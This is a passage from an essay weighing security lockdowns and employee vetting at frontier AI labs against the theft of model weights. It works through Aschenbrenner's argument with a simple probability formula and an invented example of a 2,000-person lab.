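Aschenbrenner argues that a lockdown is worth the delay it would cause. If security measures slowed American research by 10%, he reasons, the United States would still keep 90% of its progress as an advantage over China, whereas without them China would steal everything and the United States would have no advantage. A longer lead would also give American companies more time to make their models safe. A company that accepted the delay alone might fall behind its competitors, so he thinks all of them should accept it. He also expects the government to demand strict security eventually, and believes a sudden crackdown would disrupt research more than gradual tightening.

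His comparison of 90% with nothing assumes that China will certainly steal everything without a lockdown and nothing with one. We can relax that assumption. Let *s* be the share of progress lost to the extra security, *p* the chance that theft wipes out the lead under present security, and *q* the chance under a lockdown. Then a lockdown is worthwhile when:

*(1 − s) × (1 − q) > 1 − p*

With a 10% slowdown and a 50% chance of theft at present, a lockdown only has to reduce that chance below about 44%. But if the chance is 10% to begin with, even perfect security would do no better than break even. The argument therefore depends mostly on how likely theft is now and how much a lockdown would reduce it. (The formula treats a stolen lead as worthless and leaves out the benefits of extra time for safety work.)

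Nobody has good public figures for the drawbacks or benefits of a private lockdown. Aschenbrenner cites one security expert's estimate that even after a crash effort by private companies to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights of the most advanced models if this were its top priority. On that view, a private lockdown might bring most of the drawbacks without enough of the benefit, and only a government project would be adequate. He also predicted in 2024 that crucial research breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but the public can't tell whether he was right, because a successful theft might remain secret.

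Supporters of risk-based vetting dispute the estimate of a 10% slowdown, which may be too optimistic if the rules drive away a large share of the best researchers. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota for a secret project. Arnold's proposal and the SL5 draft are partly a response to this concern, since both reserve the strictest measures for the most dangerous models.

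Risk-based vetting protects ideas less well than model weights. A company can easily list the people who can copy a file, but it is harder to list everyone who understands a new training method, especially if researchers discuss their work freely, as they did at Los Alamos. Lockdown would protect such ideas better, but the company would lose some of the discussion that produces them.

The case for strict limits on access to model weights is strong even if theft is fairly unlikely, because the limits burden only a few people. Protecting ideas would mean imposing compartments and security clearances on most researchers, and I would need much better evidence that companies are losing valuable secrets before accepting that.

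### An example with 2,000 employees

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory has 2,000 employees, 50 of whom can move the model weights. Four employees are hostile, and one of them is among the 50. The laboratory's investigators have 10,000 hours for vetting. They could give everyone a light check of five hours or give only the 50 a deep check of 200 hours each.

| | Light checks on all 2,000 | Deep checks on the 50 |
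|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching each hostile person checked | 20% | 60% |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 2% | 5% |
| Hostile people caught, on average | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of catching the one who can move weights | 20% | 60% |
| Innocent people flagged | About 40 | 2 or 3 |

Light checks catch slightly more hostile people overall, but deep checks are three times as likely to catch the one who could steal the model. They also put far fewer innocent people under suspicion. If that person would do harm *W* and each of the other three would do harm *I*, deep checks prevent more harm when:

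*0.6W > 0.2W + 3 × 0.2I, or in other words W > 1.5I*

The result depends heavily on where the hostile people are. The example puts one among the 50 because a foreign service would have good reason to recruit there. If hostile people were spread evenly through the workforce, the 50 would include only 0.1 of them on average, and a weight thief would have to do nearly 20 times as much harm as each of the others for deep checks to be the better choice.

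The two-person rule would reduce the risk more than either kind of check. If the rule stopped nine out of ten attempts by one person to copy the weights, a hostile employee among the 50 would have a 10% chance of succeeding with no vetting, compared with 40% if the company relied on deep checks alone. With both, the chance would fall to 4%, assuming the two defences fail independently. The rule would also flag no innocent people, though it would slow their work.

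It would do nothing about the other three hostile employees, who might steal ideas. If 30 people knew the laboratory's most valuable training methods, deep checks on them would take another 6,000 hours. Light checks on all 1,950 employees outside the original 50 would take 9,750 hours. The deep checks would be the better use of time if a recruiter was likely to target those 30, but the laboratory would first have to identify them.
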